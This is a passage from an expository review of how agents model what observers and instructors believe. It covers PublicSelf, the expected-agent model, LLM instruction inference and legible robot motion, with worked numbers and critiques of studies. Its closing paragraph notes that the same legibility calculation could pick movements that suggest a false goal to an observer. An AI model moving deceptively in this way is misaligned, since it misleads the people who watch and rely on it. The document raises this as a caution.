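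If they are right, the students responded in both of the ways that Dennett says people do when a prediction fails, by revising what they thought the agent knew and by doubting its rationality. The version that Fukuchi and colleagues tested allowed for neither. The full equation could handle the first, because it infers both the ascribed belief and the intention from the agent's actions. But it still assumes that the observer sees a purposeful agent and wonders only which purpose it has. This is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning agents, which dither most when they are lost or half-trained, which is also when a colleague is most likely to step in with advice. Fukuchi and colleagues suggest that doubt may also change how people talk. Someone who isn't sure that a robot is after anything may not say "you can get this" at all. An agent would then need to estimate how purposeful it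 looks as well as which purpose people see in it.

### Remarks still untested

In this experiment, the students moved sliders, the researchers compared numbers, and nobody spoke to the agent. The study therefore tested whether PublicSelf can estimate the attributed intention, but not whether the estimate helps an agent understand a remark. It also could not test whether an agent can judge when to heed advice by comparing $\iota^0$ with $\iota^2$, because the researchers did not build the part that infers $\iota^0$.

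To test the argument from the apple and the pear, researchers would have to let people talk freely to an agent that they sometimes misread. They could then compare an agent that interprets remarks using the intention people attribute to it with one that uses its own goal, as Sonja does, and one that asks what the person meant. The follow-up work pursued other questions. The same group used PublicSelf to generate movements that reveal an agent's goal, and the thesis adds a separate "expected-agent" model for interpreting instructions. More recently, other researchers have trained language models to predict a user's reply directly, without a hand-built chain of beliefs and intentions.

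福地 also points out that PublicSelf infers what the observer thinks entirely within the agent, without taking account of how the person responds. If it misjudges a colleague and the colleague's next remark makes this obvious, the model cannot use that remark to correct the error. 福地 therefore recommends combining the inference with explicit communication, which would include asking.

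## Interpreting instructions by inferring what the speaker expects

PublicSelf estimates what an onlooker thinks an agent is doing. To follow an instruction, an agent must first infer what the speaker wants it to do, which is a first-order inference. 福地's 2023 thesis proposes the *expected-agent model*, which estimates the goal a person expects the agent to reach and uses that estimate to learn what the person's words mean.

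Earlier methods that train agents by rewarding them for following instructions skip this estimate because they rest on the assumption that the speaker and the agent have the same goal. 福地 calls a mismatch between their goals *goal asymmetry*. It arises easily when users don't know what an agent is for. For example, a visitor who tells a parcel robot to go left may want it out of the doorway, while the robot's reward depends only on parcels.

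### Learning words from rewards

An earlier method from the same group shows why the mismatch matters. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) used a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which a rocket has to land softly on a pad, in this case on the left, in the centre or on the right. A simple rule stood in for a human expert and signalled "fall to the left", "fall straight down" or "fall to the right", but the program was not given the meanings of these signals.

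To work out what the signals meant, the program kept only the highest-reward episodes, on the assumption that a rocket that scored well had probably obeyed them. It sorted the movements in those episodes into eight clusters and labelled each cluster with the average of the signals that had accompanied it. To announce what the rocket was about to do, the program then simulated the rocket's policy 60 steps ahead, found the cluster that the resulting movement belonged to and displayed that cluster's label.

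Nine students, five of whom saw the labels, watched the start of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down. The two groups differed significantly on only two landings. In one, the rocket fell straight at first and then swerved far to the right, and the labels helped. In the other, it drifted gently left while the labels stayed near "straight down" and misled the students. With 20 comparisons, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance, so the experiment is very weak evidence that the labels help.

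The assumption about rewards is a bigger problem, because a rocket's reward measures its success at its own goal. If the expert wants the rocket on the left pad and it lands perfectly on the right one, it scores highly while ignoring every instruction. The program would then learn that "fall to the left" describes a movement to the right.

### The expected-agent model

The expected-agent model drops the assumption that the expert and the rocket have the same target pad. *Explaining Intelligent Agent's Future Motion on Basis of Vocabulary Learning* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2022) presented the model in English the year before the thesis. The agent starts with no information about which pad the instructor wants or what the instructor's words mean, and it has to infer both at once. This is difficult because it would need the words to work out the pad, but it learns the words by noting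 which ones accompany movements towards that pad.

The model has five modules:

- The *policy* chooses the rocket's actions, given the rocket's own goal.
- The *predictor* simulates the policy and returns the states and actions of the next $N$ steps.
- The *translator*, $f(u \mid \mathbf{s})$, gives the probability that instruction $u$ describes a stretch of movement $\mathbf{s}$.
- The *instructor model*, $M(g \mid h)$, looks at the history $h$ of a whole episode, including every instruction, and gives the probability that the instructor wants goal $g$.
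- The *evaluator*, $E(g \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a})$, adds up the reward that a stretch of movement would earn under each goal and turns the totals into probabilities.

Training adjusts the translator and the instructor model to reduce two *losses*, numbers that measure how badly a module is doing. The translator's loss is

$$L_f = -\left(\sum_{g} M(g \mid h)\, E(g \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a})\right) \log f(u \mid \mathbf{s})$$

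The logarithm term trains the translator to link the instruction with the movement that followed it. The bracket weights this training, and is large when the movement suits the instructor's probable goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructor says "Go left", and that $M$ gives the left, centre and right pads probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The rocket then moves left, which the evaluator scores at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for those pads. The bracket comes to $0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59$. If the rocket had moved right, with the evaluator's scores reversed, the bracket would be 0.17. The translator therefore learns about three and a half times as much from the leftward movement. A program that assumed the instructor shared the rocket's goal, the right pad, would use weights of 0.1 for the leftward movement and 0.7 for the rightward one, so it would learn that "Go left" means moving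 right.

The instructor model's loss works in the other direction:

$$L_M = -\frac{1}{|\beta|}\, f(u \mid \mathbf{s}) \sum_{g} E(g \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) \log M(g \mid h)$$

When the translator recognises a movement as the one the instructor asked for, the goal which that movement serves is probably the instructor's. The loss is low when good matches between words and movements coincide with good guesses about the goal. The number $\beta$ is the average of $f$ multiplied by the average of the sum, and it stops the model from lowering the loss by shrinking both. With this scaling, the loss averages 1 if the two are unrelated and less than 1 if they rise together. (The thesis prints $\beta$ without the absolute value, which would make it negative and reverse the ranking.)

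When 福地 trained both modules together, the results did not converge. The working version has three stages. A separate network first sorts the episodes into three groups by their instructions, without information about which group belongs to which pad. There are six ways to match three groups to three pads, and the program trains a translator for each. It then keeps the matching with the lowest $L_M$. This reduces the instructor model's learning to a choice among six matchings, but with ten goals there would be more than 3.6 million.

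When two estimates are each updated using the other, they can also reinforce each other's errors. 福地 sees the same loop between people. Someone who firmly believes that another person likes them will take a curt reply as shyness, and then believe it more firmly. The rocket has some protection because its evaluator has the exact reward for each pad, whereas a robot in an office would have to guess at much of this.

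### Testing the translations and announcements

福地 used a simulated instructor again. It gave the instruction "Go left" when the rocket was to the right of the instructor's target pad, "Go right" when the rocket was to the left, and "Fall straight down" otherwise. It gave no feedback on whether the rocket had obeyed. One rocket had trained for 150 million steps and another for 500,000. Each supplied 3,200 episodes, half for training and half for evaluation.

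福地 first tested whether $L_M$ picks out the right matching. In 100 runs, 福地 compared the right matching with each of the five others, and the right one had the lower loss in 97.0% of the comparisons for the unskilled rocket and 97.4% for the skilled one. But the program chooses correctly in a run only if the right matching has the lower loss in all five comparisons. The 15 failed comparisons with the unskilled rocket could have fallen in as few as three runs or as many as 15, so the program chose correctly in between 85% and 97% of runs.

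For the second test, 福地 trained two other translators. The benchmark learned from an instructor who shared the rocket's goal. The *ablation*, a version with one part removed, learned from an instructor with a different goal but treated the two goals as the same. The accuracies below show how often each translator agreed with the benchmark. The last column comes from a separate study in which people predicted where the rocket would land.

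| Version | Accuracy, unskilled rocket | Accuracy, skilled rocket | Mean error of people's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-agent model | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.172 |
| Ablation | 0.303 | 0.522 | 0.346 |
| Benchmark | – | – | 0.176 |
| No announcement | – | – | 0.260 |

With the unskilled rocket, the ablation did no better than picking one of the three instructions at random. That rocket often crashed or left the screen, so it also gave the expected-agent model fewer examples of obedience to learn from. Fukuchi supplied the correct matching for this test, so the accuracy figures don't reflect any errors in choosing it.

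To study people's predictions, 福地 recruited 100 people online and excluded 14 who failed a quiz about the task. The rest watched parts of 20 flights and chose the number on the moon's surface nearest to where they thought the rocket would land five seconds later. Some groups also saw bars showing how well each instruction described the coming movement. The rocket could use these bars to show its next movement in words people already use, even when its goal was not readable.

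The announcements cut people's average error by about a third. Neighbouring numbers were 0.2 apart, so the average miss fell from about 1.3 numbers to about 0.9. The ablation's announcements made people's predictions a third worse than no announcement did, which is strong evidence that goal asymmetry matters when an agent reuses a person's words. The expected-agent model and the benchmark did not differ significantly, but those groups had 18 and 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

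The study did not test whether learned words are better than words chosen by a designer. A programmer could easily have written "left" and "right" labels for this rocket. 福地 argues for learning the vocabulary because some robots have motor commands that are much harder to describe, and because users bring their own words. The study also did not have any participants instruct the rocket. Real instructions are irregular and inconsistent. The model also assumes that the instructor and agent choose from the same known list of goals, but a real user may want something that isn't on it.

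### Unclear instructions and language models

The expected-agent model starts with no knowledge of what words mean. 福地 names dictionaries and collections of text as one of the most promising ways to improve it. A large language model already has this knowledge, so it doesn't need 1,600 flights to learn what "left" means, but it still has to infer what a speaker doesn't say.

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) introduces a task called Instruction Inference, which tests whether an agent can infer what a speaker expects from it. A simulated person, the *principal*, wants to reach a gem in a small grid of walls, locked doors and coloured keys. The principal walks part of the way, then gives one instruction to an agent that can fetch keys or unlock doors. In one scenario, the principal stops beside a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem is behind both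 that door and a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings the red and yellow keys.

The task has 20 scenarios. Eight instructions are clear, six are *incomplete* (they omit something the agent needs to know), and six are *ambiguous* (they have more than one interpretation). The distinction comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners look for an implied meaning when a speaker seems to break the rules of cooperative conversation.

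Saad and colleagues' agent, Tomcat, is a language model with a prompt that explains the game. They tested two versions. The *commonsense prompt* contains two worked problems and nearly the same information that human participants received. The *few-shot chain-of-thought prompt* contains seven examples with step-by-step reasoning. It also adds rules, including an instruction to use theory of mind to infer which gem the principal wants. They ran both prompts on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B, and gave the same task to 52 students, who each did ten scenarios.

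| Agent | Prompt | Goal identified | Best actions chosen | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Commonsense | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Seven examples | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Commonsense | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Seven examples | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Commonsense | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Seven examples | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| Students | – | 80% | 86% | 71% |

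GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students when they had the seven examples. GPT-4o's lead over the students in identifying goals amounts to about one scenario, since each scenario is worth five percentage points to a model. The students, however, had only two worked problems and no advice to use theory of mind. Some of their plans lost marks mainly because they left out what the principal would do next, which the seven examples showed the models how to include. When the models and students had the same information, the students did much better than GPT-4o, but their lead over DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. Both models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

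The errors show where a literal interpretation fails. "Give me a red key for this door?" requires two red keys, because a second red door blocks the way to the gem. DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearest key, and its output wrongly described the other as unreachable because of walls. People struggled most with "Can you go get the red key?" in a grid with two red keys, one of them behind a blue door. The principal was walking towards a blue key, so the agent should have fetched the accessible red one. 56% of participants identified the goal, as did both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 when given the seven examples.

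The models also had to classify each instruction as clear or unclear. With the commonsense prompt, GPT-4o recognised all 12 unclear instructions but had an overall accuracy of 60%, which means it called all 20 unclear. With the seven examples, it still misjudged five of the eight clear ones. An agent that asked a question whenever it judged an instruction unclear would ask its partner many unnecessary questions.

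### One request, interpreted twice

Saad and colleagues argue that first-order reasoning is often enough to resolve unclear instructions between cooperating partners, and associate second-order reasoning more with persuasion, negotiation and deception. First-order reasoning is enough in their task because Tomcat has no errand of its own for the principal to misread. But one of their instructions would require more if the agent were already busy, so first-order reasoning isn't enough for every helpful exchange.

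The principal asks the agent, "Can you help me unlock the blue door there?", but the grid has two blue doors, A and B. Suppose each leads to a different gem. The principal has been walking towards A, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the principal wanting the gem behind A and 0.2 to the gem behind B (these numbers are invented). If the agent considers only the principal's goal, it should unlock A.

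Now suppose that the agent was on its way to pick up a key lying beside A when the principal spoke. The principal can't see the key and thinks that the agent is going to unlock A. People seldom ask for something that they think is already happening. Say that a principal who wanted A would make the request with probability 0.1, perhaps out of impatience, and one who wanted B would make it with probability 0.9. The probability that the principal means A is now

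$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

The agent should unlock B, an answer that it could not have reached from its own goal or the principal's alone.

If the principal had seen the agent standing idle, they would have been equally likely to make the request for either door, so the second-order step would have left the probability of A at 0.8. Second-order inference changes the interpretation when the speaker has misread the agent and this affects what they would bother to say.

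The intention a speaker attributes to an agent can make a meaning more or less likely, depending on the kind of remark. The colleague who thought the robot wanted a pear offered it one, so the attributed intention made the pear the more likely meaning. In the grid, the principal is asking for help and believes that A is taken care of, so the attributed intention makes A less likely. An agent therefore has to recognise whether it is hearing an offer or a request before it can use its estimate of the attributed intention.

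The expected-agent model's experiments could not capture this effect because the simulated instructor considered only the rocket's position and the target pad. It kept giving the instruction "Go left" when the rocket was already speeding left, whereas a person who saw where the rocket was heading might say nothing or tell it to slow down. A model trained on instructions from such people would need to consider what they expected the rocket to do without instruction.

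An agent could get some of the information it needs from what its partner doesn't know. Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*, studied pairs of people building materials together in a block world, where each player had only part of the plan. They trained a network on 160 such sessions to predict which steps were missing from each player's plan. On a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms, it scored between 71 and 75 on the partner's missing steps and between 17 and 21 on the player's own. The partner's were easier to predict partly because there were fewer candidates. They had to be among the steps the player already had, while the player's own could be any link between two sub-goals.

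The result suggests that an agent can often tell which facts its partner lacks. It doesn't show that a network could detect a mistaken belief about a partner's goal, because these players shared a goal. But in the grid, an agent that realises the principal can't see the key beside A has a reason to suspect that the principal has misread its approach.

With the numbers above, however, B is the better choice only if the agent is at least 84% sure that the principal thinks it is about to unlock A. The agent will often be less sure, because PublicSelf's estimates matched people's judgements poorly when the agent's movements were misleading. If the principal can hear it, the agent should ask which door to unlock.

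## Legible motion: moving so that an observer can tell the goal

An agent can prevent some misunderstandings, instead of asking questions to clear them up later, by moving in a way that makes its goal clear. For example, a robot heading for the left of two doors can keep to the left wall from the start, so that a colleague knows early which door to hold open.

Roboticists call motion *legible* when an observer can tell its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed mathematical models of legibility and predictability and found in experiments that the two can conflict. They concluded that robots need to plan their motion differently to work smoothly with people.

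### Predictable, legible and explicable behaviour

People who watch a robot reason in two directions. If they know its goal, they expect certain movements, and if they see its movements, they infer a goal. Researchers use three terms for behaviour that suits this reasoning:

- *Predictable* behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.
- *Legible* behaviour reveals the goal early to an observer who doesn't know it.
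- *Explicable* behaviour makes sense to the observer as the pursuit of some goal, even if several goals remain possible.

The definition of explicable behaviour follows Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*. They use "predictable" a little differently, for behaviour whose next step is easy to guess.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right one of two cups standing close together. Someone who knows the goal will expect a straight reach. But most of that path would work almost as well for reaching the left cup, so someone who doesn't know the goal can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for until near the end. If the arm first swings out to the right, the goal is clear much sooner, but the movement is longer and less like what an informed observer would expect. Explicability can also conflict with legibility. If a robot moves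 up the middle of a hall with three doors at the end, it is clearly going to one of them, but an observer can't tell which.

Bayes' rule explains why a detour can be informative. Suppose an observer thinks that a robot is equally likely to be going to the kitchen or the storeroom. A direct step that is equally likely under both goals leaves the observer at 0.5. Now suppose that the robot takes a detour instead, which it would do with probability 0.2 if it were bound for the kitchen and 0.02 if it were bound for the storeroom. The probability of the kitchen becomes

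$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.10}{0.11} \approx 0.91$$

The detour is unlikely under either goal, but it is ten times as likely under one as under the other. To infer the goal, the observer needs only the usual assumption that the robot is roughly efficient, whereas partners have to learn the meaning of a signal based on convention.

A detour takes extra time, and whether it is worth it depends on what the colleague does after learning the goal early. Suppose the direct trip takes 10 seconds and reveals the goal after 7, while the detour takes 12 seconds and reveals it after 2. If the colleague then needs 6 seconds for their own part of the job, the pair finishes in 13 seconds with the direct trip and 12 with the detour. If the colleague needs only 2 seconds, the direct trip is faster, at 10 seconds against 12.

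### Scoring a movement by the goal it suggests

An arm moves continuously, so it has no short list of steps with a probability for each. The formula in Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead compares how much effort the movement so far would waste under each possible goal. Let $S$ be the starting position, $Q$ the current position and $\xi_{S\to Q}$ the path between them. $C$ is the cost of a path, and $V_G(q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from position $q$ to goal $G$. The probability that the observer assigns to $G$ is then

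$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

Here $P(G)$ is the prior and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponents combine into $-(C[\xi_{S\to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S))$. The quantity in parentheses is the waste, which is the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the path so far minus the cost of the best path from the start.

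The following numbers for the two cups are invented. Partway through a straight reach for the right cup, the arm has wasted nothing if its goal is the right cup and 0.2 units if its goal is the left one. With equal priors, the observer gives the right cup a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.55$. An arm that swings out to the right might have wasted 0.5 units if its goal is the right cup and 2.5 if its goal is the left one, which raises the probability to $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$.

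The predictable planner looks for the path with the lowest cost. The legible planner looks for the path that gives the true goal, $G_R$, the highest average probability along the way:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger early in the movement, because almost any path reveals the goal near the end. The arm exaggerates its motion by detouring to the right because that maximises this score, so nobody has to program the exaggeration.

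However, the score is flawed because it depends only on the difference in waste between the goals and ignores how large the waste is. Suppose a wild path wasted 10 units if the goal was the right cup and 14 if it was the left one. The formula would give the observer 0.98 confidence in the right cup, but a real observer would probably think that the arm had broken down. The formula can't represent that possibility, just as the 2018 version of PublicSelf couldn't represent the students' doubts about whether the agent had a goal.

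In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) keep the robot's path within a *trust region*, which limits how far it may depart from what the observer expects. In their studies with novice users, optimising the legibility score inside this region made the motion significantly more legible. Outside it, people became significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended. This is good evidence that a legible robot needs such a limit, and the right limit has to come from tests with people because the formula can't supply it.

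### Making tea with a robot

In the 2015 study, 18 people filled tea orders together with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person fetched ingredients from bins of the matching colour. People could start only after working out which cup the robot was reaching for. Each person did the task with legible motion, predictable motion and *functional* motion, which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. The main test was the third of four orders, where the two possible cups were far from the robot and close to each other.

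People identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. Legible motion made no difference in the first order, where the cups stood well apart, because a straight reach was already clear enough.

The total time for the ambiguous order did not fall significantly. Videos showed that some people who had inferred the right cup early hesitated as they worked and looked back at the robot to check. This seems sensible with an unfamiliar robot, and they might stop checking after a week of working with it, but the study gave them only a practice round and then one round with each kind of motion.

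Dragan and colleagues also gave every movement the same duration. This made the comparison of inference times fair, but it meant that the legible arm took no extra time to follow its longer path. At a fixed speed, it would have arrived later, so the results don't show whether the earlier inference outweighs the delay.

With functional motion, people took significantly longer both to identify the cup and to finish. The researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible, to cover cases in which a planner that ignores observers happens to mislead them. The gap would presumably have been smaller with an average functional path.

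Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall. They also tended to rate it higher than predictable motion on fluency and trust, but these differences were not significant.

Surprisingly, people tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable, although the practice round had accustomed them to predictable motion. Some even called the straight reach "inefficient" or wrongly recalled it going towards the other cup first. Dragan and colleagues think that people rationalised what they saw, so the motion that made the job easier seemed in hindsight like the one they would have expected. They then asked 16 people online which of two videos better matched their expectations, with no cup to identify. These people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time, which fits the explanation. A designer who wants to know whether a robot moves as people expect should therefore ask them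 before they work with it, or at least in a task that doesn't depend on guessing its goal.

The functional motion came from a planner that samples arm positions at random. People nevertheless described the robot as searching for a cup, playing with them on purpose or having "its own agenda", and one said it had "tricked me". A couple of people rated it the most intelligent of the three. These people drew false conclusions because they took the intentional stance.

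### When the observer can't see everything

Everyone in the tea study could see both cups. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier algorithms for legible motion implicitly assumed an observer who could see everything, and they add the observer's viewpoint to the calculation. They address how well an observer can make out a robot arm's movement, for instance when depth is hard to judge or something blocks the view. Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) consider an observer who also lacks facts about the room, such as where one of the possible targets is.

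Their simulated room contains an apple and a pear. The agent can see both from its starting position, and the observer watches from a fixed spot with a limited view. Every half second, the agent accelerates forward or turns left or right. The researchers compared two ways of making its motion legible. One uses PublicSelf, which accounts for the observer's limited view. The other, *FalseProjective*, treats the observer as sharing the agent's beliefs.

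The difference matters when the agent wants the apple, a pear lies right beside it, and the observer can see only the apple. The agent can go straight to the apple or begin with a curve that keeps well away from the pear. These invented probabilities show how the two moves look with and without knowledge of the pear:

| First move | What the observer knows | Probability of the move if the apple is the target | Probability of the move if the pear is the target | Resulting probability of the apple |
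|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Both positions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Curve | Both positions | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Straight | Only the apple's | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Curve | Only the apple's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

FalseProjective uses the first two rows and selects the curve, which should bring the observer's estimate to 0.83. But as far as the real observer knows, the pear could be almost anywhere else. The observer sees that the agent doesn't turn towards a visible apple, and the estimate drops to 0.33. In the version of this scene that Fukuchi and colleagues simulated, the detour could make the agent seem to want something behind the observer.

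With PublicSelf, the agent chooses each action as follows:

1. It samples possible states of the room and updates its PublicSelf estimates for them.
2. It takes the action that its ordinary policy recommends as the default.
3. For each available action, a trained network predicts the next state. PublicSelf then gives the probability that the observer would attribute the true intention to the agent after seeing that action.
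4. The agent compares the most revealing action with the default. It switches only if the rise in probability is large enough to justify the cost of departing from its policy.

The threshold in the last step serves a similar purpose to Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region. Without it, the agent would always take the most revealing action, so it would make very wide turns and take a long time to reach the fruit. If the threshold were a simple number, the earlier detour, which raised the observer's confidence by 0.41 (from 0.5 to 0.91), would pass at 0.3 and fail at 0.5. Fukuchi and colleagues set their threshold by hand. They suggest that reinforcement learning could set it instead, because the best value depends on the situation and on how much it matters that the observer understands. In one of their examples, legible motion made the trip 16% longer.

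They worked through five scenes, two of which hid both fruits from the observer:

| What the observer can see | Ordinary motion | FalseProjective | PublicSelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fruits | Heads between them, then turns | Curves towards the target from the start | Same curve |
| Only the target | Goes straight to it | Makes a detour that seems to ignore it | Goes straight to it |
| Only the other fruit | Seems at first to head for the visible fruit | Makes a detour to avoid this impression | Same detour |
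| Neither fruit | Takes its usual route | Makes a detour that conveys nothing | Takes its usual route |

PublicSelf therefore produces a new path only when that path would help the observer tell the goal. When the target is the only fruit in view, the efficient path is also the clearest, so a legible agent should keep its policy unchanged.

### Tests with networks and with people

To test more than a handful of scenes, Fukuchi and colleagues trained five neural networks to stand in for observers. Each network received images from the observer's position and estimated which fruit the agent was after. The networks were trained on 1,847 conditions in which all three kinds of motion were identical, so that training wouldn't favour any of them, and then tested on 695 conditions in which the motions differed.

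Ordinary motion scored highest for the first two time steps, and PublicSelf did from the third step on. PublicSelf's lead was significant from steps 4 to 12 over ordinary motion and from steps 6 to 10 over FalseProjective. The effect sizes were small, at most 0.29 against ordinary motion and 0.17 against FalseProjective. The lead over FalseProjective was significant only when the agent knew something about the fruits' positions that the observer didn't, as one would expect if the benefit comes from modelling the observer's view.

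However, it is unclear what the second comparison involved. The paper describes the test set as leaving out conditions in which the observer can see both fruits, which would be the most obvious cases without an information asymmetry. The networks also always treat the agent as wanting one of the fruits, whereas people can doubt this.

They then recruited 12 students, who watched the agent and pressed one key for the apple, another for the pear, or neither while they were unsure. Each student saw nine scenes with each kind of motion, including the five in the table.

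When both fruits were visible, students identified the target sooner with either kind of legible motion than with ordinary motion. When only the target was visible, they identified it later with FalseProjective than with PublicSelf, which took the same straight path as ordinary motion. These results match the predictions, but Fukuchi and colleagues based them on the share of correct answers over time and did not report a significance test for speed.

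In the scene where only the wrong fruit was visible, students answered faster with PublicSelf than with ordinary motion, but not with FalseProjective, even though PublicSelf and FalseProjective produced the same path. The researchers suggest that FalseProjective's roundabout movements made the students more cautious, and two students did remark on them. Pointless detours in other scenes may therefore have made the students slower to trust the useful detour in this one. With only 12 participants, chance explains the difference equally well.

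The students made few mistakes in the first two scenes with any kind of motion. When only the wrong fruit was visible, ordinary motion misled all 12 of them within two seconds. The two kinds of legible motion, PublicSelf and FalseProjective, both reduced the errors, with no difference between them. The students also found both clearer than ordinary motion but did not rate one above the other. The researchers had expected the students to find FalseProjective less consistent, but they didn't.

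The case for modelling the observer's view therefore rests on faster inference in a small study and on the evidence from the networks. I would be surprised if a larger study found no effect in the scene where only the target is visible, because the reason for the effect is so simple, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The experiments also made the agent's job easy, since the observer's view was fixed, as in 2018, and this time the agent knew from the start where both fruits were.

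### Going where the observer can see

When neither fruit is in view, PublicSelf leaves the agent on its usual route, because no single action would tell the observer anything. An agent that plans further ahead could first go somewhere visible. Lepers and colleagues provide a framework for this, which extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. The agent plans over the state of the world together with the observer's belief about it, and its reward depends on that belief. The choice of reward determines the kind of behaviour:

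- For legibility, the penalty grows with the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal.
- For explicability, the penalty is the probability the observer gives to the agent moving at random.
- For predictability, the penalty is the probability that the observer's best guess about the next action or position is wrong.

In one simulated maze with three possible goals, the observer can see only a single row of cells. A legible agent bound for the left goal walks to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before going on. Each time the agent appears or disappears there, the observer becomes more confident that it is heading for the left goal. When the goal is in the middle, the agent does the same at the middle cell. Judging by the published figures, this lengthens its trip from about 12 moves to about 20.

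By contrast, an explicable agent heading for the left goal in the same maze goes directly to a visible cell that fits all three goals, which makes random movement an unlikely explanation. It then takes the quickest route to its goal. The observer can tell that the agent has a goal but not which one.

Rewarding an agent only for predictable actions can produce absurd behaviour. In another maze, such an agent found a place where it could choose "down" forever. The observer thought the agent was somewhere else but kept predicting "down" correctly, and the agent never reached its goal. Adding a small penalty for each move solved the problem.

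Lepers and colleagues did not test whether people interpret the legible agent's behaviour as their model observer does. The model observer treats every reappearance as further evidence for the left goal, but a person who saw a robot step in and out of view several times might well decide that it was stuck. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, people did lose confidence when motion became too strange. The framework also gives the agent full knowledge of the world and of everything the observer sees, which a real robot would have to estimate.

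### Legible leaders and longer plans

The tea study gave all movements the same duration, so it could not compare the time a detour adds with the time it saves a partner. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) measured both together in simulated teams in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six pieces of food, and a follower had to infer the next piece from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up food alone. The leader had learned either an efficient policy or a legible one, learned from rewards for actions that point to the current goal rather than to the others.

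Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes. On the other two, the difference was about one step. On the larger grids, from 10 by 10 to 20 by 20, the follower identified each piece of food about 8 to 17 steps sooner. The leader's detours therefore saved the team more steps than they added, at least when the food stayed in place.

Legible movement helped less reliably in a second task, where two hunters had to catch seven prey that could run away. On a 10 by 10 grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps and teams with an efficient leader about 113. On the two larger grids, the teams did not differ significantly. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader's direct approach gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the follower's slower inference. They propose that a leader could switch between legible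 and efficient behaviour as the situation changes.

No people took part in these experiments. Each follower was a program that used Bayesian inference to work out the goal, as does the observer model in the leader's reward. A human follower may draw other conclusions from the same movements, so the gains could be smaller in a human-agent team.

Legibility is also useful for plans made of distinct actions, such as loading a parcel, driving and unloading. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), which cites no work newer than 2020, shows how to produce legible plans without building a special planner. An existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method then translates each plan into the observer's model of the task, which may leave out some actions or details, and scores how clearly the translated plan indicates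 the goal. It selects the plan with the best score after a penalty for length.

To score a plan, the method divides the length of the shortest plan for each goal by the length of the shortest plan for that goal that includes the actions seen so far. If a goal normally takes 10 steps but would take 20 with those actions, the ratio is 0.5, and the observer should consider that goal less likely than one with a ratio of 1. The formula for robot arms uses the same idea of wasted effort.

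Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems in each of nine standard planning domains. The averages show how much the length penalty matters:

| Length penalty | Legibility compared with the shortest plan | Length compared with the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

These averages combine very different results. With no penalty and an observer who sees every action, plans for stacking blocks became 2.44 times as legible but 6.24 times as long, partly because repeating a loop of actions can keep raising the score. Kitchen plans became 1.43 times as legible and only 1.26 times as long. Plans in the intrusion-detection domain did not improve. A designer therefore can't expect one penalty to suit every task.

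This study had no human observers either, and Persiani and Hellström leave it to future work to test whether their score matches people's judgements. The three recent papers extend legibility to hidden movements, teams and symbolic plans, but the evidence that people understand such behaviour still comes from the earlier studies of simpler motion.

### The same calculation can mislead

An agent that can find the action most likely to reveal its goal can also find the one most likely to suggest a false goal. Fukuchi and colleagues note this about PublicSelf. In the kitchen and storeroom example, a robot heading for the storeroom could take the detour that is ten times as likely if the goal is the kitchen. The observer would then give the true goal a probability of 0.09.

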